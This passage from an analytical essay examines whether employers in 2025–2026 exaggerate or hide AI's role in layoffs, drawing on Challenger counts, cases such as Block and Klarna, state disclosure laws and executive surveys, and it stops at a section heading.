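The increase in planned hires is a weak basis for that conclusion because hiring is seasonal. It was 37% through August, 3% through September and 36% through November. September and October accounted for 79% of the year's planned hires in 2025, so the growth rate depends on when retailers and delivery companies announce their holiday jobs. 李 (2026) reported for a Chinese financial news site, in *美国9月企业裁员人数创四年同期新低，但招聘意愿降至十五年同期低谷*, that employers announced 90,787 planned hires in September 2026, the fewest for that month since 2011. Andy Challenger attributed employers' caution about hiring to energy costs, the war with Iran,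 higher interest rates and the cost of health care, and did not mention AI. Bramwell (2026) reported in *U.S. Companies Announce Fewest October Job Cuts in Three Years* that hiring plans picked up in October as companies prepared for the holidays.

Even the strong months for hiring plans look strong only compared with a very weak 2025. Employers announced 486,914 planned hires from January through July 2019, and 741,089 in the same months of 2022. Planned hires also aren't filled jobs, and in August Andy Challenger said that employers did not seem to be filling the new positions quickly.

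The difference between the 477,033 announced cuts and the 107,500 planned hires doesn't measure net job losses, because most employers hire without announcing it, so the count of hiring plans misses far more than the count of cuts does. The table's breakdown by industry is more informative than the total. Manufacturers planned nearly half of the hires announced from January through August, and Andy Challenger described the demand as "work that happens on a floor rather than a screen". Technology companies planned 17,231 hires and announced 149,023 cuts through July.

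## What employers gain and risk by naming AI

An employer that blames AI for a layoff is addressing investors, staff and the government at once, and the explanation can help with one audience and hurt with another. In Challenger, Gray & Christmas's monthly report on the July 2026 figures, Andy Challenger said that naming AI can win over investors while driving away current and prospective employees. He thought this was why companies had gone from hedging about AI to "aggressively citing it".

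His explanation is incomplete. If naming AI has both a benefit and a drawback, a company could choose to name it or not, so something must have changed between 2025 and 2026 to make more companies name it. Perhaps investors became keener on companies that shrink with the help of AI, or perhaps AI was doing more of the work and companies had less reason to hedge.

### What each audience makes of it

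A company that blames a layoff on weak demand is telling investors to expect lower sales, and one that blames overhiring is admitting that its managers made a mistake. AI is a more flattering reason because it suggests that the company can produce as much with fewer people, and outsiders can't easily check whether that is true. Naming AI may also help a company that has spent heavily on the technology and is under pressure to show a return. *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that companies were under that pressure by October.

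Companies have reason to be more careful in official filings than in other statements to investors, because a misleading filing can lead to legal action. In its annual filing of June 22, 2026, the software company Oracle wrote that adopting AI had reduced its workforce and might continue to do so, according to National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026). Oracle also reported that its workforce had fallen from 162,000 to 141,000 over the year. But it did not say how many of those 21,000 jobs AI had eliminated, and its statement about AI would be true even if the number were 500.

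Employees who hear that AI replaced their colleagues may expect to be next and look for other jobs. Andy Challenger told Human Resources Director that executives should ask whether AI is making people feel less connected to their company. Sarah Rodehorst, chief executive of a human resources vendor, told Bloomberg in June 2025 that blaming a layoff on AI carried "real reputational risk", according to Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). Both deal with employers, so they are well placed to hear such worries, but neither measured how many workers or applicants a company loses by naming AI.

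Customers could react well or badly when an employer attributes job cuts to AI. A company that sells technology to other businesses is also promoting its products when it says AI lets it run with fewer people. A hospital or an insurer probably has less to gain from telling customers that software has replaced the people they used to deal with.

Naming AI as the reason for job cuts can also create obligations. Doing so would have required Montefiore to meet with union leaders. National Law Review reported that New York state senator Michelle Hinchey proposed a tax in 2025 on companies that cut staff because of AI, but later dropped it because she had no good answer to where the money should go. An employer that expects such a tax to be proposed again has a reason not to leave a record of AI layoffs now.

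The reasons to name AI are therefore strongest at publicly traded technology companies, which may help explain why technology dominates the AI-attributed cuts. Some employers without a share price also name AI. The law firm Baker McKenzie, which its partners own, cut between 600 and 1,000 employees in February 2026 as part of a shift toward AI tools.

### The case that employers exaggerate

AI washing means presenting a layoff made for other reasons as a result of AI. Suppose a company hired 2,000 too many people in 2021, and its growth then slowed. It would eventually have to cut those jobs with or without AI. If it waits until 2026, it can describe the cut as technological progress, and an outsider who sees only the announcement can't tell whether AI caused it.

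Employers could have relabeled many cuts as AI-related, because cuts attributed to other reasons fell by more in Challenger's totals than AI-attributed cuts rose. The speed of the change is also suspicious. Employers attributed 75 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2025 and 38,579 in May 2026. Companies usually need longer than that to reorganize work around new software, but they can copy one another's explanations within weeks.

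Still, programming did change quickly. Gustav Söderström, co-chief executive of the music service Spotify, told investors in February 2026 that the company's top developers had written no code themselves so far that year, according to DL News' *Jack Dorsey’s Block slashes 40% of staff in major AI-driven restructuring*. He too was speaking to investors, so his claim calls for some caution. But if it is roughly right, a sudden rise in AI-related cuts among programmers is not so implausible.

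In a Gallup survey published in June 2026, only 1% of laid-off workers named AI as the primary reason for their layoff, National Law Review reported, whereas employers blamed AI for 24% of announced cuts through July. Both figures could be accurate without any AI washing, because many laid-off workers lost jobs at employers that never announced a layoff. If announced cuts were, say, one in twenty of all layoffs, and AI caused 24% of them, those AI-caused cuts would make up about 1.2% of all layoffs. Workers may also not know why they lost their jobs, and Gallup cautioned that its figure might miss restructurings that AI made possible but employers did not attribute to it.

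### The case that employers conceal

The count may be too low, because Andy Challenger suspected in 2025 that some companies were writing "technological update" to avoid press coverage of AI. Amazon may be another example. Its chief executive denied that AI was behind the cuts of October 2025. When the company cut another 16,000 jobs in January 2026, its chief financial officer, Brian Olsavsky, attributed the cuts to cost reductions as Amazon increased its AI spending, according to DL News. Neither executive's explanation mentioned AI doing the employees' work, and if it was, both explanations would have helped Amazon avoid saying so.

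Employers that hide AI's role in job cuts are harder to identify than those that exaggerate it. Reporters can check a company's claim about AI by looking for earlier overhiring or asking which tasks the software performs, but few people think to ask about AI when a company attributes cuts to "restructuring". Critics would therefore find more cases of AI washing than of concealment even if the two were equally common, so the number of known cases is weak evidence of whether 112,713 is too high or too low.

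### Block's 4,000 job cuts

Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, is the best-known case. On February 26, 2026, its founder and chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that it would lay off more than 4,000 of its 10,000-plus employees. He put the news at the start of the quarterly letter to shareholders (SiliconANGLE, 2026) and argued there that "intelligence tools" had changed what it means to build and run a company (Kurtenbach, 2026). Block had laid people off several times before but had never cited AI. Dorsey also predicted that most companies would make similar cuts within a year, according to *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff* (Angelo, 2026).

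Challenger did not publish its entry for Block. If it attributed 4,000 of Block's cuts to AI, they made up about a third of the 12,304 AI cuts in January and February and 3.5% of the 112,713 in 2026.

Block's shares rose more than 20% before the market opened the next morning. This is weak evidence that investors reward companies for naming AI, though people often cite it as proof. Block published strong results on the same day, with gross profit (revenue minus the direct costs of what it sells) up 24% to $2.87 billion. Investors may also like the savings from 4,000 fewer salaries, whatever the reason for the cut. To isolate the value of mentioning AI, a study would have to compare many companies with similar layoffs and results, only some of which named AI, and measure each share price against the rest of the market.

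The main rival explanation is overhiring. Block had about 3,835 employees in 2019 and about 13,000 at its peak in 2023, according to the market news site Parameter. Dorsey admitted he had overhired during the pandemic by building separate structures for Square and Cash App, but said the company had corrected this in mid-2024. The headcount only partly supports his claim. By early 2026 it had fallen by up to 3,000 from its peak, but it was still more than 2.6 times the 2019 level. Block's business had grown too, so the larger staff doesn't prove that the company was still overstaffed.

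Block was also cutting jobs before it mentioned AI. *Jack Dorsey's Block slashes nearly half its staff in AI bet* (Mason, Bloomberg) reported that the company had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged. On February 7, 19 days before Block announced the larger cut, *Dorsey's Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) reported a plan to cut roughly 1,000 jobs at most. AI tools cannot have improved enough in that time to explain a fourfold increase. Either management had already been considering the larger cut, or it changed its mind about how many jobs to cut.

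Amrita Ahuja, Block's chief financial officer, rejected the overhiring explanation. "I don't think this is about bloat," she told Fortune (2026) in March, saying that the company was giving its teams powerful tools to work more efficiently. She and Dorsey had considered a single "bold, decisive" restructuring to match where they believed the world was heading. The cut was therefore partly a bet on what AI would be able to do, rather than a response to work it had already taken over.

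Fortune also reported that Block's gross profit per employee had risen from about $750,000 in 2024 to $1 million in 2025, and would reach about $2 million in 2026 if the company met its targets. Most of that doubling would come from dividing by fewer employees. A company that makes $10 billion in gross profit with 10,000 people makes $1 million per person. If it lays off 4,000 of them and still makes $10 billion, it makes $1.67 million per person, whether or not AI does any of the work.

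Weak demand fits the facts less well. Revenue from Block's bitcoin business fell by almost 20%, but Cash App and Square were both growing. Block also laid off at least one person it had hired only weeks earlier to build AI, according to Fortune (2026). One such case does little to refute Dorsey's account, but it shows that the cuts went beyond people whose tasks AI could do.

Block's later results show that it could manage without the 4,000 people, at least for a while. In August, Dorsey said that Block was developing and releasing products faster than before and that other businesses could copy its approach, according to *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* (Adams, 2026). Gross profit in the third quarter was 22% higher than a year earlier, close to the 24% growth before the layoffs. This growth counts against the fear that Block had cut too deeply, but it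 is weak evidence of why the jobs were unnecessary, because an overstaffed company would also keep growing after a layoff.

Adjusted operating income, a measure of profit that leaves out some unusual costs, rose 92% to $923 million in the same quarter. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) credited this almost entirely to Cash App's lending business. The published figures support that reading, since they imply that gross profit rose by about $580 million and adjusted operating income by only about $440 million. The costs between the two therefore rose by about $140 million, even though Block had far fewer employees. Rising loan losses may have offset some of the payroll savings. Block's shares rose 15.3% on November 4, the day after the results, but SmartArena's *Block* (2026) cautioned that nobody can reliably attribute the rise to a single event.

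From this evidence, I think overhiring and a lagging share price gave Block reasons to cut jobs, and AI made its managers willing to cut far more of them. Without AI, Block would probably still have cut some of the 4,000 jobs, but neither the results nor the executives' statements show how many.

### What employers tell New York

New York's layoff filings can show what employers say when investors are not the main audience. Since March 2025, the state's labor department has asked companies that file WARN notices whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers that check the box must name the technology. The state's rules apply to private businesses with at least 50 full-time employees in New York, according to *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025).

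National Law Review reported that, after a little more than a year, over 160 companies had filed notices and none had marked the box. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reported the same result in December for the first year.

Zero is a striking answer because the department asks about all automation, not just AI, and the technology need only have contributed. Employers seem much more willing to mention it in public. The website SkillSyncer had recorded 267 layoffs in various industries by July 1, 2026, and found that employers explicitly cited AI or automation as a contributing cause in 56% of them, according to National Law Review. The list is not a random sample and probably leans toward layoffs that made the news.

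If 5% of companies filing in New York had AI-related layoffs and all of them answered honestly, the chance that none of 160 companies would mark the box would be about 1 in 3,700. If the true share were 1%, the chance would be about one in five. So either very few of these companies had layoffs that automation contributed to, or some that did left the box blank.

The first possibility is more plausible than it may seem. A few very large announcements made up most of the AI-attributed cuts in 2025, so the share of companies involved was much smaller than the share of jobs. Of the 112,713 cuts in 2026, employers announced 75% from April through July, mostly after the form's first year had ended. The zero therefore doesn't directly contradict Challenger's total.

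There are good reasons to doubt that a blank box means AI played no part in a layoff. Marking the box brings an employer no reward from investors and might attract bad publicity. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that the state had not made clear what counts or whether employers must answer. A company that reorganized a department around new software could also persuade itself that the reorganization, not the software, caused the layoffs. The best check would be to find companies that blamed AI in a letter to shareholders and see what they told the state about the same layoffs.

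### Laws that would require an answer

Lawmakers have begun to ask for more than a checkbox.

| Measure | Status | What employers must report |
|---|---|---|
| New York's WARN form | In use since March 2025 | Whether technology or automation contributed to a layoff, and which technology |
| Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 | In effect since October 2026 | Whether a layoff is connected to AI or other technological change |
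| California's SB 951 | Signed September 30, 2026 | The jobs, the tasks and the type of system, if AI or automation was a substantial cause |
| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Passed the legislature in June 2026; not yet signed in late August | Yearly estimates of jobs lost, added and left unfilled because of AI |
| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Introduced in November 2025; not law | Quarterly figures on AI-related layoffs, unfilled jobs, hiring and retraining |

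California's law is the most detailed of those signed by governors. It keeps the state's existing thresholds, 60-day notice period and penalties, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. If AI or other automation caused a layoff "in whole or in substantial part", the employer must state at the top of its notice that the notice is for a technology displacement. The employer must also list the jobs affected, the tasks it will automate and the kind of system involved. The state will publish a quarterly summary. Giella reports that the law takes effect in July 2027, although the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), sets no starting date.

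In June, the bill covered only layoffs caused "in whole" by AI or automation, according to Thomson Reuters (2026). Almost any employer could have fallen outside that definition by pointing to a second cause, as Visa or Block easily could. The version that passed closes that gap but does not define "substantial", so employers still have to make the judgment that Challenger's researchers make now.

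The New York act would reach further, applying to businesses with more than 50 employees and to publicly traded companies of any size that do business in the state, according to the text in Smith Moses' *Businesses Must Report AI Hiring*. They would have to estimate how many workers AI had displaced, how many they had hired because of AI, and how many vacated positions they had left unfilled because of it. The last estimate would include losses that Challenger's count usually misses, such as the 30 empty posts in the invented insurer's legal department.

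The sponsors of the AI Labor Information Act were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it on August 27, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Seyfarth (2026) warned employers that the outcome may not be known until the end of December. Hochul has vetoed other major AI bills under pressure from business, according to the CHRO Association, which represents personnel executives. A separate bill would add an AI disclosure to New York's WARN law and ask for the percentage of positions affected, but the last action BillTrack50 lists is its referral to a committee in January.

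Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), which the Senate sent to committee. The bill would require large companies and federal agencies to report AI-related job impacts to the Labor Department every quarter, according to MeriTalk. Three House members introduced a version in June 2026. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counts the Senate bill among six on AI's labor market effects that members of Congress introduced in the year to mid-March 2026.

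Lawmakers now rely on Challenger's figures to justify legislation. The sponsor's memo for the New York act cites research suggesting that AI adoption "was responsible for almost 55,000 layoffs in 2025". Both the number and the words "responsible for" match Challenger's 2025 year-end report.

### Better data or more careful wording

Requiring employers to report could improve the data mainly because they would have to answer the same question about every large layoff, including those they would rather not discuss. California's demand for a list of tasks is especially useful because outsiders can check it in a way they can't check a statement like "AI played a key role." For example, if a company reports that software will take over its translation work, researchers can later find out whether it still pays translators.

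Critics doubt that employers can reliably report AI's role in layoffs, even if they try. David Kertai, a researcher at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy institute, told National Law Review that most AI tools make workers more productive instead of replacing them outright, so it is often unclear when AI has contributed to a layoff. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law warned that adding up employers' inconsistent answers could lead lawmakers to faulty conclusions, and suggested getting data on AI use from the companies that develop it.

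Their objection is strongest against the New York act, under which employers would count workers displaced "in full or in part" by AI. Suppose AI speeds up a team of ten by 10%, sales fall by 20%, and the company lays off two people. One employer in this position might report two workers displaced in part by AI, another might report one, and a third might report none because the fall in sales alone would have led it to cut two jobs. All three answers would be defensible. The state could reduce the problem by including worked examples on its reporting form, but it would still be collecting employers' opinions about what would have happened without AI.

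Andy Challenger said that regulation would make companies more careful in their announcements and make the effect of AI on jobs "more opaque". In California, a company that credits AI in a shareholder letter but leaves it out of its WARN notice gives regulators and its former employees' lawyers a contradiction they could use against it. The company can avoid this by naming AI in both places or in neither. If many companies choose neither, Challenger's AI count will fall even if AI is eliminating as many jobs as before.

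Penalties are unlikely to prevent that. The New York act would allow fines of up to $500 a day for failing to report, with 90 days to fix the problem, but it sets no separate penalty for a poor estimate. An employer that reports zero every year would be hard to challenge without access to its internal plans. But New York would have to publish only combined figures, so an honest answer would attract less attention than a press release, and an exaggerated one would do little to raise a company's share price.

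So far there is no sign that employers nationwide are becoming less willing to name AI. AI-attributed cuts jumped in November 2026, the second month after California's governor signed the new law. That is only a weak test of Challenger's prediction, because Procter & Gamble and Allstate, the likely source of most of the jump, have their headquarters in other states. California will be a better test. The state accounted for 93,722 of the job cuts announced from January through July, about 20% of the national total, so its notices could eventually provide many layoffs to compare with what the same employers told their shareholders.

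## The ways AI can lead an employer to cut jobs

California's new notices will list the tasks that an employer is automating, but AI can lead an employer to cut jobs without doing any of the workers' tasks. Managers may cut jobs because they expect AI to do the work later, or because they want to spend the payroll money on AI. A company may also lose customers to AI, or reorganize around it and want people with different skills. Each of these causes has different evidence, and Challenger's count doesn't separate the causes.

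### When AI already does the work

Most jobs consist of many tasks, so automating one task rarely eliminates a job by itself. Suppose AI automates 15% of each person's work on a team of ten. That frees up one and a half people's worth of time, but each person still has 85% of their work left, so the employer has to redistribute tasks before it can cut anyone. If the workload grows by about 18%, the team needs all ten people full-time again.

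Employers can also use the time AI saves in other ways. Andy Challenger told *Human Resources Director* about a large company whose AI answers employees' questions about the staff handbook and their benefits. This gave HR staff more time to talk to people about their careers, and he mentioned no job cuts. *Three steps for CFOs to turn AI time savings into business* (Gibson, 2026) cites the research firm Gartner as saying that productivity gains at most organizations are too small to reduce headcount consistently.

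In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna reported that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two-thirds of its customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents, according to *上头AI裁员的老板里，超过一半都后悔了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. Finextra reported that Klarna's workforce had also shrunk from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year. The reduction came through attrition, and Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, hoped to get down to 2,000 employees.

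In May 2025, Siemiatkowski admitted that Klarna had focused too much on cost and ended up with "lower quality", according to Fortune (2025). The company began recruiting human agents. This was only a partial reversal, though people often cite it as proof that AI failed at Klarna. The recruits were to work remotely in an "Uber-type" arrangement, and Siemiatkowski hoped they would eventually replace Klarna's few thousand outsourced agents, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. Klarna still wasn't replacing most employees who left. By November 2026, it was directly hiring only a "small number" of skilled people for customer service, a spokesperson told Fortune (Hong, 2026, *‘AI rebounding’*). AI had evidently taken over many simple chats, but Klarna could not do without 700 people as easily as its first figures implied.

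In 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia planned to cut 45 jobs after introducing an AI customer service system. 虎嗅网 reported that calls to human staff rose instead of falling, and the bank withdrew the cuts.

Montefiore's 12 nursing jobs would be a good American test case. If the hospital now reviews as many cases as before, just as accurately and without sending the work to a contractor, the software has probably replaced the nurses. A growing backlog, or new reviewers at an outside firm, would be evidence against that.

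### Cutting jobs before AI can do them

Some managers cut jobs because they expect AI to take over the work soon. Until it does, the remaining employees have to do more, or some of the work doesn't get done. If the managers are right, the layoff will look like ordinary automation a year later, but if they are wrong, the company may have to hire again.

Block's cut of more than 4,000 jobs was partly such a bet. Syndio, which makes software for setting pay, made a smaller one in May 2026, when it laid off staff to become leaner for the AI era. Its chief executive, Maria Colacurcio, expected the remaining employees to stay because the job market was weak, but some of the people Syndio most wanted to keep resigned. In August, it reopened positions and rehired Jonathan Vidales, a labor economist it had dismissed in May, according to 虎嗅网. The rehiring shows that Syndio cut too deeply, but it isn't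 clear evidence that AI did the work badly, since the resignations alone could have left the company short of people.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 financial executives near the end of 2025 for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. On average, executives at companies with at least 500 employees reported that AI had reduced employment at their companies by 0.01% in 2025, and expected it to reduce employment by 0.7% in 2026. These averages are rough because respondents chose from ranges, such as a decrease of 1% to 5%, and the researchers used the midpoints.

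When weighted to represent the whole economy, the executives' answers imply that AI would reduce employment by about 502,000 jobs in 2026, or less than 0.4% (95% confidence interval: about 262,000 to 741,000). *CFOs admit privately that AI layoffs will be 9x higher this year* (Angelo, 2026) compared that estimate with the roughly 55,000 cuts that Challenger attributed to AI in 2025. The comparison is misleading because the executives forecast the change in total employment, which also reflects jobs left unfilled and people hired because of AI, while Challenger counts only announced cuts.

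A larger survey, of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, had a similar result. More than 90% reported no measurable effect of AI on employment at their companies, according to People Matters' *90% of firms see no measurable AI impact on productivity or jobs*. On average, the executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

Executives have so far predicted more AI layoffs than their firms have made. In 2025, the New York Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, found that 13% of service firms in its area expected to lay off workers because of AI within six months. About the same share had expected to a year earlier, but very few had done so. The bank's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports that in August 2026, 4% of service firms using AI said they had laid off workers because of it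 in the previous six months, up from 1% in 2025. The two surveys cover different half-years, so this is only a rough test of the 2025 forecast.

*AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) reports a Gartner survey of 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. About 80% of the companies that had tried AI or other autonomous technology had reduced their workforces, and the rate was nearly the same whether their returns were high or low. If employers usually waited for results from AI before cutting jobs, the companies with high returns should have cut jobs more often. Many of the companies with poor returns may have cut jobs in the hope of future results, or for reasons unrelated to AI.

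These surveys cover companies in general, not particular layoffs, so we can't use them to work out how many of the 112,713 cuts were based on results and how many on expectations. But they give us reason to doubt that most of the cuts followed proven results.

### Paying for AI with payroll

An employer can also cut jobs to pay for AI, even if AI never does the work. In April 2026, Andy Challenger said that whether or not individual jobs were being replaced by AI, "the money for those roles is", according to Blumenfeld. He was talking mainly about technology companies, which often cited their spending on AI.

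Microsoft and Meta have said they needed to cut staff to free up cash, according to Angelo. A company that decides to buy more chips might have to find savings elsewhere and dismiss some recruiters. The remaining recruiters would then take on more work, or the company would recruit fewer people.

Layoffs can pay for only part of the largest AI projects. If an employee costs $250,000 a year in pay and benefits, cutting 4,000 jobs saves $1 billion a year. A company that spends $50 billion a year on data centers may well want those savings, but they would cover only 2% of that spending.

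Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, studied hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by US public companies over five years. He reports in *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) that AI-related layoffs became more frequent as AI investments did. Improvements in AI alone could explain both increases. But some companies laid people off before investing, to free up capital, so AI tools they hadn't yet bought can't have taken over the work. Share prices barely moved on average when companies announced the layoffs, so Block's 20% jump was not typical.

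Some companies plan to keep cutting jobs to pay for AI. In August 2026, Gartner surveyed 150 finance executives at companies with at least $250 million in revenue. *Enterprises risk undermining AI returns* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 54% planned to fund increases in AI spending in 2027 by cutting jobs and costs in sales and administration. That figure includes savings unrelated to jobs. *Workforce cuts risk undermining AI investments* (Woollacott, 2026) gives more detailed results, in which only a quarter of the executives named savings on headcount or consultants as a source of funding, and just 4% named savings from AI they already used.

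Budgets that move money from salaries to AI would help confirm that a company cut jobs to pay for AI. Evidence that the company had already paid for its AI projects with new money, or that it spent the savings on something else, would count against this explanation. Jobs cut for this reason may be easier to restore than automated ones. If the company later spends less on AI, it could hire recruiters again, because it still has recruiting to do.

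The surveys also give very different impressions of how common these cuts are. In a KPMG survey reported in March 2026, only 9% of US chief executives planned to reduce their workforce that year because of AI investments, while 55% expected to hire more people as a result, according to Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026). In Gartner's August survey, 41% of the finance executives planned overall workforce cuts and 43% planned to increase headcount in 2027. Those cuts could be for any reason, and finance executives may be quicker than chief executives to think of savings.

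### Losing customers to AI

AI can also eliminate jobs at a company that doesn't use it if customers stop buying what the company sells. Chegg, an American company that sells online study help, announced in October 2025 that it would cut 388 jobs, about 45% of its workforce. It blamed AI and a drop in visitors from Google. Students could now get answers from a chatbot instead of paying Chegg, and Google was showing AI-written answers above its links to other websites.

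The case that Chegg lost customers to chatbots would be stronger if former customers said they had switched, or if sales fell most for the services that chatbots replace most easily. It would be weaker if students had moved to a cheaper human tutoring service or if fewer people were studying. Chegg had also grown quickly when schools closed during the pandemic, so it might have lost some of those customers anyway.

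Challenger could easily miss cuts like these. An employer whose former customers now use AI may know only that its sales are falling, and blame weak demand. Challenger's researchers would then have no reason to list the cuts as caused by AI.

### Wanting different skills

Visa's job cuts fit this route better than direct replacement, because the company wanted to invest in other parts of its business. If such a company cut 1,000 jobs and added 1,000 others, its headcount would stay the same, but Challenger would still count 1,000 cuts.

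People who lose old jobs may not get the new ones. Baslandze and colleagues found that finance executives expected the share of employees doing routine clerical work to fall by more than two percentage points by 2028, mostly at large companies. They expected the share in skilled technical jobs, such as engineering and data analysis, to rise, mostly at small companies. A claims clerk who loses a job at a large insurer might have to retrain and find work at a smaller company.

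Researchers could check whether Visa needed different skills by looking at the jobs it advertises after the layoffs. If it hires people with skills that the dismissed employees lacked, its explanation is plausible. If it fills much the same jobs in a cheaper country, the cuts were closer to offshoring, however the announcement described AI's role.

### Jobs that disappear without a layoff

An employer can reduce its workforce for any of these reasons without announcing anything. It can leave jobs empty when people resign, as Klarna did, or cancel plans to hire. Challenger usually doesn't count these reductions. People looking for their first job may be among those harmed.

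In the New York Fed's August 2026 survey, 15% of service firms using AI said they had hired fewer people because of it, and 4% said they had laid people off. Another 13% had hired more people because of AI, and just over a third had retrained workers. These are percentages of firms, not jobs, so they don't show whether AI raised or lowered total hiring at these firms.

Job losses hidden in reduced hiring are also hard to verify. An employer that hired 10 people instead of 20 may honestly say that AI did the work of the other 10, but in a weak year it might have hired only 12 even without AI. The claim is more convincing if the employer's workload grew while its staff shrank.

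### When employers hire people back

Rehiring suggests that an employer cut too many jobs, but surveys disagree widely about how often it happens. In July 2026, the staffing firm Robert Half found that 32% of US hiring managers whose organizations had cut positions because of AI later had to restore the same or similar ones, Hong reported. Careerminds, which sells services to companies that lay people off, surveyed 600 HR staff who had taken part in layoffs. Among companies that had cut jobs because of AI, 35.6% had refilled more than half of the positions and another 32.7% had refilled between a quarter and half, according to 虎嗅网.

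Both firms have a financial interest in the subject because they earn money when employers hire or dismiss people. The people they surveyed also may not represent all employers. A company may rehire because it needs more people, even if AI is doing everything the company expected. In Robert Half's survey, 39% of the managers who had restored positions cited growing demand for their business.

The least believable result comes from SHL, which sells tests for assessing employees and applicants. Hong reported that 19.1% of its American respondents said AI had replaced them and their employer had then asked them back. The finance executives' survey covers an economy of about 125 million jobs, 19.1% of which would be almost 24 million. Challenger attributed only 184,538 job cuts to AI from 2023 through July 2026. Even if its count misses most AI-related losses, a gap that large suggests that SHL's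 sample was unrepresentative or that many people misunderstood the question.

In June 2026, Ford hired and promoted 350 experienced engineers after AI quality control tools performed worse than it had expected, according to Hong. Ford is often cited as another company that laid off workers because of AI and then took them back, but the hires and promotions don't show that it had done this with the 350 engineers.

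Some employers bring back the jobs they cut, but on worse terms. The research firm Forrester expected companies to quietly reverse half of the layoffs they attributed to AI, though some of the jobs would move abroad or pay less, 虎嗅网 reported. 虎嗅网 also described a worker whose employer offered the job back at 40% less pay six weeks after an AI layoff. If a company moves a job abroad, the American worker has still lost it, but AI is not doing the work.

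Many of these failures involved older systems. Klarna's assistant dates from early 2024 and Commonwealth Bank's from 2025, and the 2026 surveys asked about layoffs that had already happened. As of late 2026, AI models often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so a company that had to rehire programmers in 2025 might not need to now. But better models would not have stopped Syndio's employees from resigning, and some of Klarna's customers may still want to talk to a person.

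### One layoff of 1,000 jobs, counted two ways

How many job cuts AI caused depends on what "caused" means. A narrow definition includes only cuts where AI now does the former worker's tasks. A broad definition includes every cut that would not have happened without AI, regardless of who or what does the work now.

Suppose a software company announces 1,000 job cuts and gives AI as the reason. The table shows what an observer with perfect knowledge of the company would find.

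| Main reason for the cuts | Jobs cut | AI now does the tasks | Jobs that would have stayed without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers customers' questions | 150 | 150 | 120 |
| Managers expect AI to write more code | 250 | 0 | 150 |
| Payroll money goes to data centers | 200 | 0 | 160 |
| Customers use chatbots instead of a product | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| The company wants different skills | 100 | 0 | 80 |
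| Weak sales unrelated to AI | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 150 | 600 |

AI caused 150 of the cuts under the narrow definition and 600 under the broad one, while Challenger would probably count all 1,000. AI now does the work of 150 customer service agents, but 30 of them worked in an office that the company would have closed anyway, so only 120 jobs meet both definitions.

The totals can also change after the layoff. Suppose that a year later, AI does the work of 100 of the 250 programmers, and the company has rehired 80 of the others, all of whom would have kept their jobs without AI. The narrow total rises from 150 to 250, while the broad total falls from 600 to 520. Challenger's count stays at 1,000.

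Both definitions are open to dispute. The narrow total in the table counts only jobs cut because of AI that works for the company. Including those cut because of chatbots that serve its former customers would raise the total on the day of the layoff from 150 to 250. It is unclear whether the broad definition should include people whom the company hired to build AI products and then dismissed. Without AI, they would not have lost those jobs, but only because they would never have had them.

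The narrow definition is more useful for judging what AI can already do, and the broad one for judging how many job cuts it has led to. The proportions in the table are invented, so they don't apply to the 112,713 cuts. But two people who agree on every fact about a layoff could still give totals that differ by a factor of four if they use different definitions.

### Testing an employer's claim

Lightcast economist Elena Magrini told the publication Human Resources Director that employers should define the specific problem AI might solve and the outcome they want, then choose measures of success and compare the results with the status quo. Her advice can also serve as a test of employers' claims.

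Suppose an insurer says AI let it cut its claims department from 50 people to 30. The 50 people processed 10,000 claims a month, took an average of four days per claim and made mistakes in 3% of cases. If the 30 now process 10,000 claims a month just as quickly and accurately, without help from contractors or other departments, the insurer has good evidence that it needs fewer people for the same work. It should still rule out other improvements, such as a simpler claims form, before crediting AI.

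If the department now receives only 6,000 claims, there is no longer evidence that AI replaced workers, because 30 people could have handled that many at the old pace. The same is true if the insurer sends 4,000 claims a month to a contractor abroad. If the average wait has grown from four days to ten, the insurer may have saved money mainly by giving customers worse service.

Klarna's first figures passed part of this test because the company named the task and measured how much of it AI was doing, though the problem with quality appeared later. Block's higher gross profit per employee doesn't pass the test because it doesn't show which tasks AI took over.

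The test works best for the narrow definition because it compares the company with its own past. For the broad definition, the comparison must be with what the company would have done without AI. The insurer could pass the test even if it had planned to cut the same 20 jobs for other reasons. A company that dismissed recruiters to pay for chips would fail because no software took over the recruiting, even though the recruiters might still have their jobs if AI did not exist.

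## What national labor data and Lightcast's data show

If enough companies replaced workers with AI, the losses would eventually appear in national labor data, which also cover the many employers that never announce a layoff. Lightcast economist Elena Magrini told Human Resources Director in October 2026 that the labor data did not show AI replacing workers "en masse."

Magrini didn't say which data she meant. The official figures support her claim about mass layoffs, but they are too coarse to show whether AI caused all of the 112,713 announced cuts or none of them.

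### Five measures and what they miss

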